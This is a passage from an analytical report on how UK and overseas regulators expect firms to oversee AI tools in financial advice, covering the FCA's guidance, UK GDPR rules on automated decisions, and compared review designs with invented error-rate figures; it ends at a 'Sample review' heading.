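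In his foreword, Mills writes that full autonomy seems unlikely to fit well with the current regulatory framework or public opinion. This is better read as a forecast about systems that plan and act continuously for a customer than as a statement of the law, because COBS 9A already provides for advice given wholly by an automated system. Such systems are very different from a service that asks set questions and makes one recommendation.

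### Five questions about the person in the loop

The Review is most practical where it leaves the levels aside. Mills argues that saying a person remains "in the loop" will not be enough. A firm should be able to describe the person's task, what material they see, when they can step in, how the firm records their challenges and how problems are escalated. An advice firm would have to decide each of these for actual cases.

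An adviser told to "check the report" could take that to mean reading the 58-year-old's draft for errors. If the instruction were instead to "confirm that the recommendation provides for every withdrawal the client has planned", the adviser would have a specific question to answer and would look for the £30,000.

Whether she finds the mistake depends on what she receives. The report and the fact-find agree with each other, but both are wrong. The withdrawal is in the transcript and the recording. What the reviewer receives is probably the most important of the five questions for suitability work, because even a careful reviewer can't find the mistake if she has only documents that already contain it.

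Before the client receives the report, the firm can correct an error in a few minutes. Once she has invested, it may have to move £30,000 out of a fund that has fallen. The Review suggests that firms set their controls according to the risk of the activity and whether an action can be reversed. A pension fund switch is easy to reverse, but reversing it does not recover a loss suffered in the meantime.

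Recording challenge means keeping evidence of what the reviewer questioned and changed. If the adviser adds a cash holding to the AI's draft, the file should contain the original proposal, her change and the reason. This gives the firm proof that a person exercised judgement and helps it build a list of its software's mistakes. The firm loses both the proof and the information about mistakes if the final version overwrites the draft.

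Escalation means passing a problem that the reviewer cannot settle to someone who can act on it. An adviser who finds one missing withdrawal can correct it, but a third in a month is evidence that the AI note-taker is unreliable, and someone needs the authority to stop the firm using it. In a firm with one adviser, that may have to be an outside compliance consultancy, because nobody else in the firm can take the decision.

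The Review does not say what good answers look like, and it sets no minimum time for a check or share of cases to review. Mills expects stronger controls where an action is high in value or material to a customer's outcome. These could be approval before the action, supervision while the process runs, or review by exception. His examples of higher-risk work are complex complaints, disputed transactions and suspected fraud. He does not list retail advice, but a recommendation about most of someone's retirement savings surely belongs in the same group, though this is an inference.

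He also warns that oversight "is not a simple safeguard", because it weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or accept the model's output too readily. The Review does not discuss the experimental evidence on how often this happens.

### The October 2026 publication

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It had promised the examples in March after a recommendation by the House of Commons Treasury Committee. They come from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry, and its AI Lab, where firms test systems with the regulator's help.

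According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA published 20 brief case studies, arranged under the Consumer Duty, governance and operational resilience, with a section for smaller firms in each part. The scope includes tools that a firm builds or buys, tools embedded in another system, and tools that staff use to support their decisions. A sole adviser whose client-record software now includes an AI note-taker is therefore using AI in the FCA's sense, even if she never intended to buy any.

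Human oversight has its own heading in the governance part. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the features the FCA found in firms using AI safely. National Law Review adds trained oversight staff, continuing monitoring, and oversight that is meaningful rather than "a box-ticking exercise".

An escalation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that sends a case to someone for closer attention. An advice firm might choose any planned withdrawal within five years, or any mismatch between the client's questionnaire and the meeting note. A trigger works only if the record it checks contains the relevant information. One that searched the fact-find for planned withdrawals would miss the 58-year-old's case, because the fact-find lists none. One that searched the transcript for sums of money and dates would probably catch it, but would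 also raise some false alarms about holidays and new kitchens.

"Meaningful" is harder to put into practice. The contrast with box-ticking rules out automatic approval, and a firm whose advisers approve every draft within seconds should expect to have difficulty defending this. But many levels of review lie between that and a full check against the source records, and the word does not specify which is enough. UK data protection law also has a test of meaningful human involvement, with its own guidance, but the FCA may not mean the same thing by its similar phrase.

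The FCA found weaknesses in how firms govern AI. National Law Review reports that some firms had deployed AI before settling who was responsible for it, so when risks emerged they had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Some firms had no formal process for testing and approving new uses of AI. Others failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Baxter's survey found that full AI policies were rare among advice professionals, so a good part of the advice sector is probably doing what the FCA describes as poor practice.

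The trade and legal press has reported on several of the case studies. One firm used AI to improve the wording of its replies to complaints, and tested the new versions on a sample of consumers, who found them clearer, before using them. Another kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need a human adviser. A third set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI. None of these is a suitability assessment. The chatbot comes closest, but it prompts a person to step in, whereas an adviser checking a draft has to notice problems unprompted.

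Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA also warned against relying too heavily on language models to identify vulnerable customers without testing and safeguards. The warning is relevant to software that takes meeting notes, which could miss a client's bereavement or, as in the case BareRock heard of, mistake a grim joke for suicidal thoughts. The adviser who was in the room is well placed to correct either error.

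The complaints example would be the easiest for an advice firm to copy. Before using a note-taker with clients, the firm could run it on twenty recorded meetings for which an adviser has already listed the important facts, and count the facts missing from the notes. Twenty meetings would be too few to measure a rare fault, but they would show whether omissions are common and which sort of fact the tool tends to miss. The firm could then design the adviser's check around those facts.

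The publication creates no new requirements. The FCA describes its examples as "illustrative, non-exhaustive and will evolve as practice develops". They do not prescribe a single model, and firms must still decide what is proportionate. The existing rules apply in full, so a firm would not be in breach simply for ignoring the examples, but it could be in breach of the Consumer Duty or the suitability rules for what went wrong as a result.

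Lawyers have given the examples more weight than their formal status suggests, probably rightly. Lewis Silkin regards them as a sign of what supervisors will examine. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to check their policies against them, including those on recording and transcription tools. It also advises firms to be able to explain who oversees each system day to day and who is ultimately accountable. The web page's record of changes shows an edit on 1 December, so a firm working from an October summary should check the page itself.

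Mondaq also suggests that a firm at an early stage, with limited AI autonomy and extensive human involvement, may conclude that its use is fairly low-risk and that parts of the publication are less relevant to it. That is a reasonable reading of proportionality for most office work, but it needs care when applied to suitability, because the 58-year-old's £30,000 disappeared during note-taking, which involves very little autonomy. An advice firm should judge risk by what depends on the output as well as by how independently the software works.

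### The FCA's response to the Review

The FCA published the examples alongside a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026) gave the FCA's response to the Mills Review. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the FCA is building six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work. The exception is a proposed public service to improve people's financial capability. The FCA will build on existing projects instead.

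The six include the recommendation most relevant to oversight, in which Mills asks the FCA to track how firms move along the autonomy spectrum and to clarify how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply as they do, including how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. He wants expectations to be proportionate to the level of autonomy and risk. The FCA has agreed to work on this, but that does not turn the five levels into a compliance scale. The Paypers describes the FCA's focus as testing, assurance, monitoring and surveillance rather than further consultation. Any clarification is therefore more likely to reach advice firms through updated examples and supervisors' questions than through a new rule.

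Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Rusu also said the existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. One missing withdrawal that an adviser corrects in a draft is presumably too small to report, but the firm might have to report it if it then looked back and found the same omission in fifty files. A firm can only discover such a pattern if it records what its reviewers correct, so the reporting expectation is another reason to keep these records.

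Some of what the FCA says about AI and advice concerns consumers' use of general-purpose chatbots, not human oversight within firms. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* reports Rusu's remarks on these chatbots, which four in five less experienced investors under 40 have used to help with investing. Only 40% of people who use AI for advice realise that they have no recourse if it goes wrong. Rusu's answer was to make the existing boundary of regulation clearer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension has no adviser and no suitability assessment, so there is no firm's review to evaluate.

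The FCA's testing programmes may produce more specific material on advice. In a speech earlier in 2026, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, the FCA announced a new group of firms for AI Live Testing, in which firms try out systems while the regulator monitors them. The group includes Barclays, UBS and Lloyds with Scottish Widows, and the uses under test include AI in financial advice. The FCA said then that it would draw its published examples from the AI Lab, so it could well publish one in which a person reviews AI-assisted advice. That example would probably describe a large firm, and what works at a bank with a dedicated model-testing team may be of little help to a small advice firm with no paraplanner.

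Most of what the regulators know about practice so far comes from the lower levels of the spectrum. Legal 500 reports that, in a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The respondents came from across financial services, and the results describe only the firms that took part.

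### What an advice firm can infer

A firm can safely infer that the FCA does not object in principle to AI in the suitability process. The Mills Review treats summarising fact-finds, drafting suitability letters and comparing products as ordinary uses, and the October publication is about how to use AI well. The firm can also infer that an adviser's name on the file will not satisfy the FCA if the adviser did nothing of substance. The Review and the October examples agree on this, and the October examples are the FCA's own view.

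A firm can also reasonably expect a supervisor to ask for a written account of its oversight arrangements, covering who checks what, which records they use, and what prompts them to refer a case to someone else. A firm that works out its answers after something has gone wrong will be doing what the FCA criticised in October.

Level 3 is not a safe harbour, because the Review is advice to the FCA, describes the level inconsistently, and favours it only if people actually challenge the AI. Firms also cannot conclude that level 4 is prohibited. Mills expects suitability to be harder to demonstrate there, but a firm with good test results and a well-designed check might demonstrate it better at level 4 than a careless firm does at level 1.

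These statements do not settle whether a reviewer must open the source records or may rely on the draft, or whether someone must look at every case. The FCA has neither approved reading every draft as a method of oversight nor prohibited reviewing only flagged cases. Under either method, a firm must still show that it had a reasonable basis for each recommendation.

If a supervisor asked how the firm satisfied itself that its advice to the 58-year-old was suitable, a good answer would be a note showing that the adviser had compared the fact-find with the transcript, found the missing £30,000, moved that sum into cash and reported the omission to whoever is responsible for the software. Answering only that the adviser signed it off, "which is level 3", would explain little.

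## Written tests of human involvement in UK data protection law and abroad

The FCA wants human oversight of AI to be meaningful but has not defined that term. UK data protection law has a test based on the same term, which already binds every advice firm that holds clients' personal data. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the rules on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR.

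Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and significant if it has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person concerned. When a decision is both, the firm must give the person four safeguards, including the chance to have a human review it.

A firm can leave people out of a decision without breaking this law, but it then owes the client extra duties. The UK rules are looser than the EU's, which require the person's consent, a contract or a legal obligation before a firm can automate such a decision. UK firms can also rely on their own legitimate interests if the safeguards are in place, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The UK rules are much stricter when a decision uses health data, and advice firms hold a lot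 of it.

### What "meaningful" means

The Act gives little guidance on what "meaningful" human involvement is. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as predicting from a client's answers how she would react to a loss. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve.

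The same section sets a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would fall outside that definition if an official could have stepped in but never looked at it. Parliament chose different words for ordinary organisations, presumably because it wanted a human to do more than have the chance to step in.

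The details are in draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published in March 2026, with a consultation that closed in May. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), though its publications still use the old initials. On 13 November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version as due in "Winter 2026", and the previous guidance stays available until then. The draft is the regulator's latest detailed reading of the new law, but it could change.

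The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) requires involvement to be active and "not just a token gesture". The person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
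- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The person must also act before the firm applies the decision. Designing the system or entering data for it to process does not count. An adviser who runs the meeting and confirms the fact-find but leaves the recommendation to software has therefore not been meaningfully involved in the recommendation, however long she spent with the client.

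The draft also tells organisations to record how the person was involved. This overlaps with the Mills Review's five questions about the person in the loop, so one record could serve both regulators.

### Whether advice is a significant decision

The ICO reads "decision" broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what happens next. Its draft treats a video service's choice of what to recommend to a viewer as a decision, so a pension recommendation must be one too.

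There is an exception for simple rules that a person has set in advance. The ICO's example is a shop that decides which payment cards to accept and lets software apply the rule. An advice service applies this kind of rule when it keeps in cash any money the client needs within five years. A service that turns ten answers into a risk profile is evaluating the client, and so is a language model that assesses a conversation. Most automated advice probably involves some evaluation, even if parts of it follow fixed rules.

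It is harder to settle whether the advice is a significant decision. The 58-year-old can refuse the recommendation to keep her £240,000 in shares, and her legal position does not change until she accepts it, so the advice has no legal effect on its own. On this view, the significant decision is hers, and the firm has only given her an opinion.

But the law also covers similarly significant effects, which the ICO describes as an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. Its list of things to consider begins with financial circumstances and includes nudging teenagers towards unhealthy eating through recommendations. Teenagers can ignore those recommendations, so the freedom to refuse does not by itself rule out a similarly significant effect. That freedom matters even less in regulated advice, because clients pay an adviser to make a judgement they don't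 feel able to make themselves, and the firm expects them to follow it.

The draft does not use investment advice as an example. In one similar example, a bank's software automatically decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, which she could decline. The ICO uses the case to illustrate the absence of human involvement and does not say whether the decision's effect is significant.

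A recommendation about most of someone's retirement savings is probably significant, and one about where to put £50 a month probably isn't. A firm that advises both clients through the same system should apply the safeguards to both, because the ICO wants organisations to apply them to every decision unless they can confidently tell which people will be significantly affected.

Discretionary management is a clearer case, because when software assigns a client to a portfolio, her money goes into it without a later chance for her to refuse. The software evaluates her personal data and the assignment changes what she owns, so it is very likely a significant decision. Later trades may fall outside the safeguards, which cover only decisions based at least partly on personal data. When the manager sells the same fund for every client in a portfolio, the trade doesn't depend on any one client's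 data.

A client cannot refuse to be turned away, but the effect on her may be small. If an online service rejects anyone with less than £50,000, a person set that rule, so under the ICO's approach the software has made no decision. If the software instead assesses the client's answers and rejects her as too great a risk to advise, the case is closer to the ICO's example of a lettings platform that assesses whether someone may rent an expensive property. Whether the effect is significant depends on her alternatives. She loses little if she can go to another service the next day, but more if she cannot afford any other advice. The ICO names refusal of online credit as a significant effect, but treating all refusals of advice the same way goes a little too far, particularly as the FCA expects automated services to screen out people they don't suit.

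Uber's case also concerned exclusion. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million, almost 2% of its worldwide turnover, over a process that automatically suspended drivers for low ratings or suspected fraud. Uber has appealed. The fine shows how seriously a European regulator can take automated exclusion, although losing one's livelihood is much worse than losing access to an online adviser.

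### Signing a draft without reading it

An adviser who signs the software's recommendation without reading it has not been meaningfully involved. She had the authority to change it and may have had the training, but she did not assess it or consider any data.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier ICO advice that firms should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may count as solely automated. Both conditions are needed, since an adviser who approves 98 drafts out of 100 may simply have good software. But if the file also shows that she opened each draft for only twelve seconds, the firm will struggle to argue that she assessed them.

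The law concerns human involvement in the decision, not in the document. If an adviser works out in the meeting that the client should stay invested, tells the client so, and has software write the report, the adviser has taken the decision herself, even if she never reads the report. Sending the report unread would still be reckless, because the software might have recommended something else.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. UK courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Article 22A has its own wording. Still, a firm whose advisers almost never depart from the software's proposals should be wary of arguing that the software only proposes and an adviser always decides.

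An adviser who reads the draft carefully can satisfy the ICO's list by comparing the report with the fact-find, considering the alternatives and using her authority to change the recommendation. In the 58-year-old's case she would still miss the £30,000, because the fact-find omits it. The advice would then be unsuitable even though the firm had meaningful human involvement.

The firm might be criticised for its training, since a reviewer should understand the system's limitations, and one who knows that AI notes omit things has a reason to open the transcript. But the ICO asks her to consider the data on which the decision was based, which here was a faulty fact-find. The test is better read as establishing whether a person had real control over the decision. COBS separately requires the firm to have a reasonable basis for believing the advice is suitable, and a firm can meet one requirement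 without meeting the other.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that many organisations apply the test of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator's conclusion that recruitment needs more safeguards than the ICO's evidence suggests are in place. Recruitment differs from financial advice, but in both, software often produces a ranked or drafted answer and a person then adds their name to it.

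### Health data and the safeguards

For most decisions, the lack of a human reviewer adds to a firm's duties, but it can make a decision unlawful if the decision uses special category data, which includes health, ethnicity and religion. Under Article 22B, a firm may take a solely automated significant decision using such data only if the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind it, or if the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and it also meets a substantial public interest condition. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* likewise describes the rules as relaxed for decisions without such data and more onerous for decisions with it.

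This affects ordinary retirement advice. A client's heart condition may bear on how quickly she should draw on her pension, or whether an annuity (an income for life bought with a lump sum) would pay her more. If software weighs this up and the adviser signs the recommendation without reading it, the firm must have her explicit consent or meet the public interest condition. Many firms have probably not asked for consent, since they believe their advisers make the decisions. AI note-taking makes this more likely to arise because it can record health information that an adviser would have left out of the file. It would be a problem if an automated recommendation depended on an entry like the one BareRock described, where a remark about Dignitas was recorded as suicidal thoughts.

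Article 22C requires four safeguards where solely automated advice is lawful and significant. The firm must give the client information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the information has to concern the particular decision, including the factors behind it and whether profiling was involved, so a general privacy notice is not enough. The firm should also have an audit trail of the key decision points.

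The first safeguard could have helped the 58-year-old more than a reviewer who read only the draft. If the firm sent her a short list of what the software relied on (aged 58, retiring at 67, moderate attitude to risk, no withdrawals planned before retirement), she would know that the last item was wrong. But a list of only the facts the software used might not mention withdrawals, and she would have to notice the gap herself. A firm should therefore include the important things it has assumed to be absent.

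She could then ask for human intervention. The ICO uses this term for a review that the client requests after the decision, and "human involvement" for a person's part in making it. The reviewer should be suitably qualified, have the original facts the system used and consider anything new the client provides. Spot checks do not meet this duty because the client doesn't request them. The ICO also wants firms to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system.

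The firm must act on her request without undue delay and within one month, or up to three if the request is complex. That may be too slow if her money is already invested. A sensible firm would send the list of facts and offer the review before it acts on her acceptance, when she can still put £30,000 into cash at no cost.

The draft guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the regulator has had a duty to write since 12 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, courts will have to take the code into account, and it is not expected to take effect before 2027.

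### Australia and Singapore

Other countries have written standards specifically for financial advice. Most of these standards concern the people who supervise a system and do not specify who reviews each client's case.

Australia's test is the most detailed. ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (RG 255, 2016) is the securities regulator's guide for services that give advice by algorithm without the direct involvement of a human adviser. Firms that combine software with advisers should also consider it. Under RG 255, as under COBS 9A in the UK, a firm has the same obligations whether a person or a program gives the advice.

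ASIC expects the firm to have at least one person who understands the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithm, though not necessarily its code. At least one person, who need not be the same one, must have the skills to review the advice thoroughly. A firm that buys its software from a supplier still needs its own people who understand these functions. ASIC also requires at least one of the firm's responsible managers to meet the training and competence standards for advisers. The UK has no equivalent for fully automated advice on ordinary investments.

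The firm should test the algorithm before the first client uses it and regularly afterwards, keep records of changes for seven years, and be able to suspend the service if an error is likely to cause a loss or a breach of the law. Someone must sign off that the firm has done all this. A suitably qualified person should then review a sample of the advice for compliance with the law.

ASIC's guide covers the quality of the check but does not set the size of the sample. According to Mondaq's summary of the guide, the review should not be a box-ticking exercise and should cover all appropriate material, even if it lies outside the advice itself. A reviewer who followed that instruction would have a good reason to open the 58-year-old's transcript if her case was in the sample, though she might have invested by then.

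Most of this is what ASIC expects rather than a legal requirement. ASIC distinguishes what firms "must" do by law from what they "should" do. A firm that departs from ASIC's expectations is more likely to face further inquiries, but it can put its case to ASIC if it believes it can comply in another way.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines in October 2018 that apply existing rules to automated advice, as Hamblin (2018) reports in *MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services* (WealthBriefingAsia). He writes that the board and senior managers are ultimately responsible, everyone who uses the tool needs training, and the firm should employ people with the right expertise to develop and review the method behind the algorithms.

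MAS particularly favours back-testing, in which the firm feeds hypothetical answers into the tool and checks that the resulting risk profiles match its own method. This works well for a questionnaire. It would not have found the 58-year-old's problem, because testers supply complete answers and hers disappeared before the software used it. To test an AI note-taker in a similar way, a firm would have to feed it recorded conversations.

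Singapore also relaxed its licensing rules so that automated advisers without the usual track record in managing money could serve retail investors, if they had an experienced board, offered only simple funds and underwent an independent audit after their first year. Fintech News Singapore's *MAS issues guidelines to facilitate provision of digital advisory services* covers the wider package. The audit requirement is unusual because it brings in an outsider, but the audit examines the business once and not each client's advice.

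The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2017 consultation separated tools that professionals use from tools that clients use directly, according to Conventus Law (2017). The guidelines concern services with little or no contact with an adviser, so they are a poor guide to what an adviser should do with an AI draft.

The Central Bank of Bahrain's *DA-2 Algorithm Governance* requires firms to be able to suspend advice in an individual case when the client gives two or more conflicting answers to the risk questions. Firms must also test a sample of cases after the transaction. Software can easily detect conflicting answers, and a person can then find out which one is right. The suspension rule would not have applied to the 58-year-old, who had a missing answer but no conflicting ones.

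### The EU's suitability guidelines and the AI Act

UK firms still take ESMA's 2018 suitability guidelines into account, but EU firms now follow the updated *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). Firms must tell clients how far people are involved and avoid suggesting that the client decides whether an investment is suitable, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Updates Portfolio Management and Robo-Advisor Guidelines*.

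The ESMA guidelines define robo-advice as advice given wholly or partly through an automated system "used as a client-facing tool", according to a marked-up comparison, *REDLINE ESMA Guidelines 2018 vs. ESMA Sept 2022 Final Report Guidelines*. The guidelines' sections on robo-advice therefore do not apply to software that only the adviser sees, although the general duties to collect reliable information and assess suitability do.

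ESMA addressed that gap in May 2024 with a statement on the use of AI in retail investment services. It reminded firms that their management bodies are responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. It called for testing, monitoring and controls on the accuracy of the information that AI systems use. It also covered staff who use general chatbots without the firm's approval. The accuracy controls are the most useful of these for the 58-year-old, because they direct the firm to the faulty fact-find. But the statement did not require a check on each case and does not bind UK firms.

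Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it goes wrong, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), interpret the output correctly, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

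Investment advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The financial entries cover credit scoring of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An advice firm in Paris that uses AI to draft suitability reports therefore has no Article 14 duties for that task, though it could have some if the same system also scored clients for credit. The duties were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission can extend the list.

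Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't require a person to check every output. Oversight measures have to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The Act fixes a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Its drafters chose not to set a similar rule for credit decisions.

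Of the tests in the table, only the one in UK data protection law requires a person to be involved in every case before the decision takes effect. A firm can provide the safeguards instead, unless the decision uses health or other special category data.

| Standard | Who checks | What they check | When | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, meaningful human involvement (ICO draft) | A trained person with authority to change the decision | The decision and the data behind it | Before the firm applies the decision | Every decision |
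| UK GDPR, human intervention (ICO draft) | A suitably qualified reviewer | The decision, the original facts and the client's new evidence | After the client asks, normally within a month | Every request |
| Australia, RG 255 (ASIC) | A suitably qualified person for the advice; someone who understands the algorithm for the system | A sample of advice, and the algorithm | Algorithm before launch and in use; advice after the firm gives it | Regularly, with no set share of cases |
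| Singapore, 2018 guidelines | Expert staff; an outside auditor for firms using the licensing concession | The method and test risk profiles; the advisory business | During development; audit after the first year | No set share of cases |
| EU, suitability guidelines (ESMA) | Staff who understand the algorithms and can review their results | The algorithms and the advice they produce | Before launch, after changes and in use | In good time, with no set share of cases |
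| EU AI Act, Article 14 (investment advice not covered) | Competent, trained people chosen by the organisation using the system | The system's operation and output | While the system is in use | In proportion to risk, with no set share of cases |

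## Oversight designs and how each one works

To check its advice, a firm can have a person compare every case with the source records, read every draft, look only at unusual cases, or check some files afterwards. It can also use software to check other software, or monitor results across all its clients and stop the system when they go wrong. The reviewer sees different documents under each routine. One who doesn't check the recording or transcript of the 58-year-old's meeting could miss her £30,000 withdrawal, because it is missing from the AI note, the fact-find and the report.

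### Counting the errors that remain

A short formula makes the designs easier to compare:

errors remaining = N × e × (1 − f × d)

N is the number of cases, and e is the share that contain an error before anyone checks them. Of the faulty cases, f is the share that reach a reviewer, and d is the share of those in which the reviewer finds and corrects the error.

Suppose a firm gives advice in 1,000 cases a year, and in 3% of them the AI makes an error serious enough to make the advice unsuitable. Without any checks, 30 clients would receive unsuitable advice. The table gives the results for three oversight designs. All the figures are invented.

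| Design | Cases reviewed | Faulty cases that reach a reviewer (f) | Errors the reviewer catches (d) | Minutes per case | Errors remaining | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft review | 1,000 | 100% | 60% | 20 | 12 | 333 |
| Full review | 1,000 | 100% | 90% | 45 | 3 | 750 |
| Exception review | 200 | 70% | 90% | 45 | about 11 | 150 |

For exception review, the sum is 30 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), which comes to 11.1.

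Moving from draft review to full review removes nine more errors and takes another 417 hours, or about 46 hours per error. At £60 an hour, the firm would spend nearly £2,800 to prevent each additional piece of unsuitable advice. The error in the 58-year-old's case left her £7,500 worse off in a falling market. The extra checking is therefore good value if most errors are like hers, but not if most are small. The formula doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every error the same weight.

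Besides changing reviewing time, a firm can try to reduce e by reading the main facts back to each client before drafting. If this halves e, every design leaves half as many errors.

### Full review

In full review, the reviewer receives the draft report, the fact-find, the risk questionnaire, documents from the client's existing provider, and the transcript or recording of the meeting. She decides whether the fact-find fairly records what the client said and whether the recommendation follows from it, and she can change either. A good record of the review includes the AI's original draft, the passages she compared, and what she changed and why.

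She should find the missing £30,000 if she starts from the transcript and checks that each important fact reached the fact-find. Checking the fact-find against the transcript won't reveal it, because the transcript supports every entry recorded for the 58-year-old. Software that links each entry to its place in the conversation, as Aveni's does, makes this less useful check the easier one.

No UK rule requires full review of AI-assisted advice, and even the rule that a specialist must check pension transfer advice does not expressly require them to check the transcript.

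The main weakness of full review is the time it takes. An hour's conversation is around 9,000 words, which most people need nearly 40 minutes to read, so 45 minutes barely covers the transcript and the report. A hurried reviewer will search the transcript instead, and a search for "£30,000" will miss a client who said "thirty grand". Full review also relies on complete and accurate records. A reviewer can't identify a need that the client never mentioned, and if the software transcribed "thirty" as "thirteen", only the recording would reveal the mistake.

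### Draft review

In draft review, the reviewer receives the finished report, perhaps with the fact-find, and approves it, edits it or sends it back. The file then contains her name, the time and any edits. If she changes nothing, a careful approval and a careless one leave the same record, unless the software logs how long she had the document open.

Many firms worked in roughly this way before AI, with a paraplanner drafting and an adviser approving. The adviser's role is similar in the Mills Review, where the adviser "directs and signs off" an AI recommendation. A paraplanner who drafts a report works from the client's records and can ring the adviser when something looks wrong. If software drafts the report instead, the adviser's approval looks the same as before, but the firm may have lost the only person who went through the records.

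Draft review is good at finding errors visible in the text. A reviewer who knows the products will notice a wrong charge, a recommendation that contradicts the stated attitude to risk, or a paragraph about a spouse the client doesn't have. The 58-year-old's report contains no such errors, so a paraplanner or outside compliance consultant would rightly approve it on the evidence supplied.

The adviser who met the client might do better, because she can check the draft against her own memory of the meeting. She may well ask where the £30,000 went if the draft arrives the same afternoon, but she probably won't after three weeks and twenty other meetings. A firm that relies on draft review should therefore have the adviser who met the client review the draft soon after the meeting.

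The 60% detection rate in the table may therefore be too high. If ten of the 30 errors were facts missing from the fact-find, and reviewers who saw only the draft caught none of them, they would have to catch 18 of the other 20 to reach 60% overall. If they caught 12 of those 20, 18 errors would remain instead of 12.

To catch more of the missing facts, the reviewer could spend five more minutes per case searching the transcript for sums of money and dates and comparing them with the fact-find. This would add 83 hours a year across 1,000 cases. If it found eight of the ten missing facts, it would take about ten hours for each one found, compared with 46 hours for each further error that full review removes. The search would still miss a need that the client described without a figure or a date.

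### Exception review

Under exception review, the reviewer receives only cases that meet set criteria. An advice firm might flag clients over 75, anyone with a serious illness, any planned withdrawal within five years, and any mismatch between the questionnaire and the meeting note. The reviewer then checks each flagged case as in full review. The choice of criteria matters more than these checks because it determines which clients' cases nobody will check. The firm should record the criteria, every change to them, and which cases met them and which did not.

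Mills expects retail financial firms to sort their AI's work by risk in a similar way. Retirement advice is hard to sort because a case can look routine when the file is missing the fact that makes it unusual.

In the invented figures, the 200 flagged cases include 21 of the 30 faulty ones. The reviewer corrects about 19 of the 21, and the nine faulty cases that were not flagged reach clients unchecked. She also reads 179 files with nothing wrong in them, more than eight for each faulty one. The result depends heavily on f, the share of faulty cases that are flagged. Flagging 200 cases at random would catch only 20% of the errors, so an f of 70% assumes that the criteria catch three and a half times as many as chance would. If f were only 40%, about 19 errors would remain.

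To learn f, a firm has to check some of the 800 cases that the criteria passed over as well as the flagged cases. Otherwise, it could wrongly believe for years that its criteria work.

Like any escalation trigger, the criteria would flag the 58-year-old's case only if the software applied them to the transcript as well as the fact-find. Most of the benefit comes from having the software check the earliest record of what the client said.

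Under exception review, if software produced the recommendations, the firm would owe the 800 unflagged clients the safeguards for solely automated decisions wherever the advice significantly affected them. The firm could not use exception review alone for pension transfers, which always need a specialist.

Some firms will want to combine designs, with full review of the 200 flagged cases and draft review of the rest. On the same figures, this would leave about six errors, far fewer than draft review alone, and take 417 hours, a quarter more. The estimate is probably optimistic, because errors that the flagging criteria miss also tend to be hard to spot from the draft.

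### Sample review

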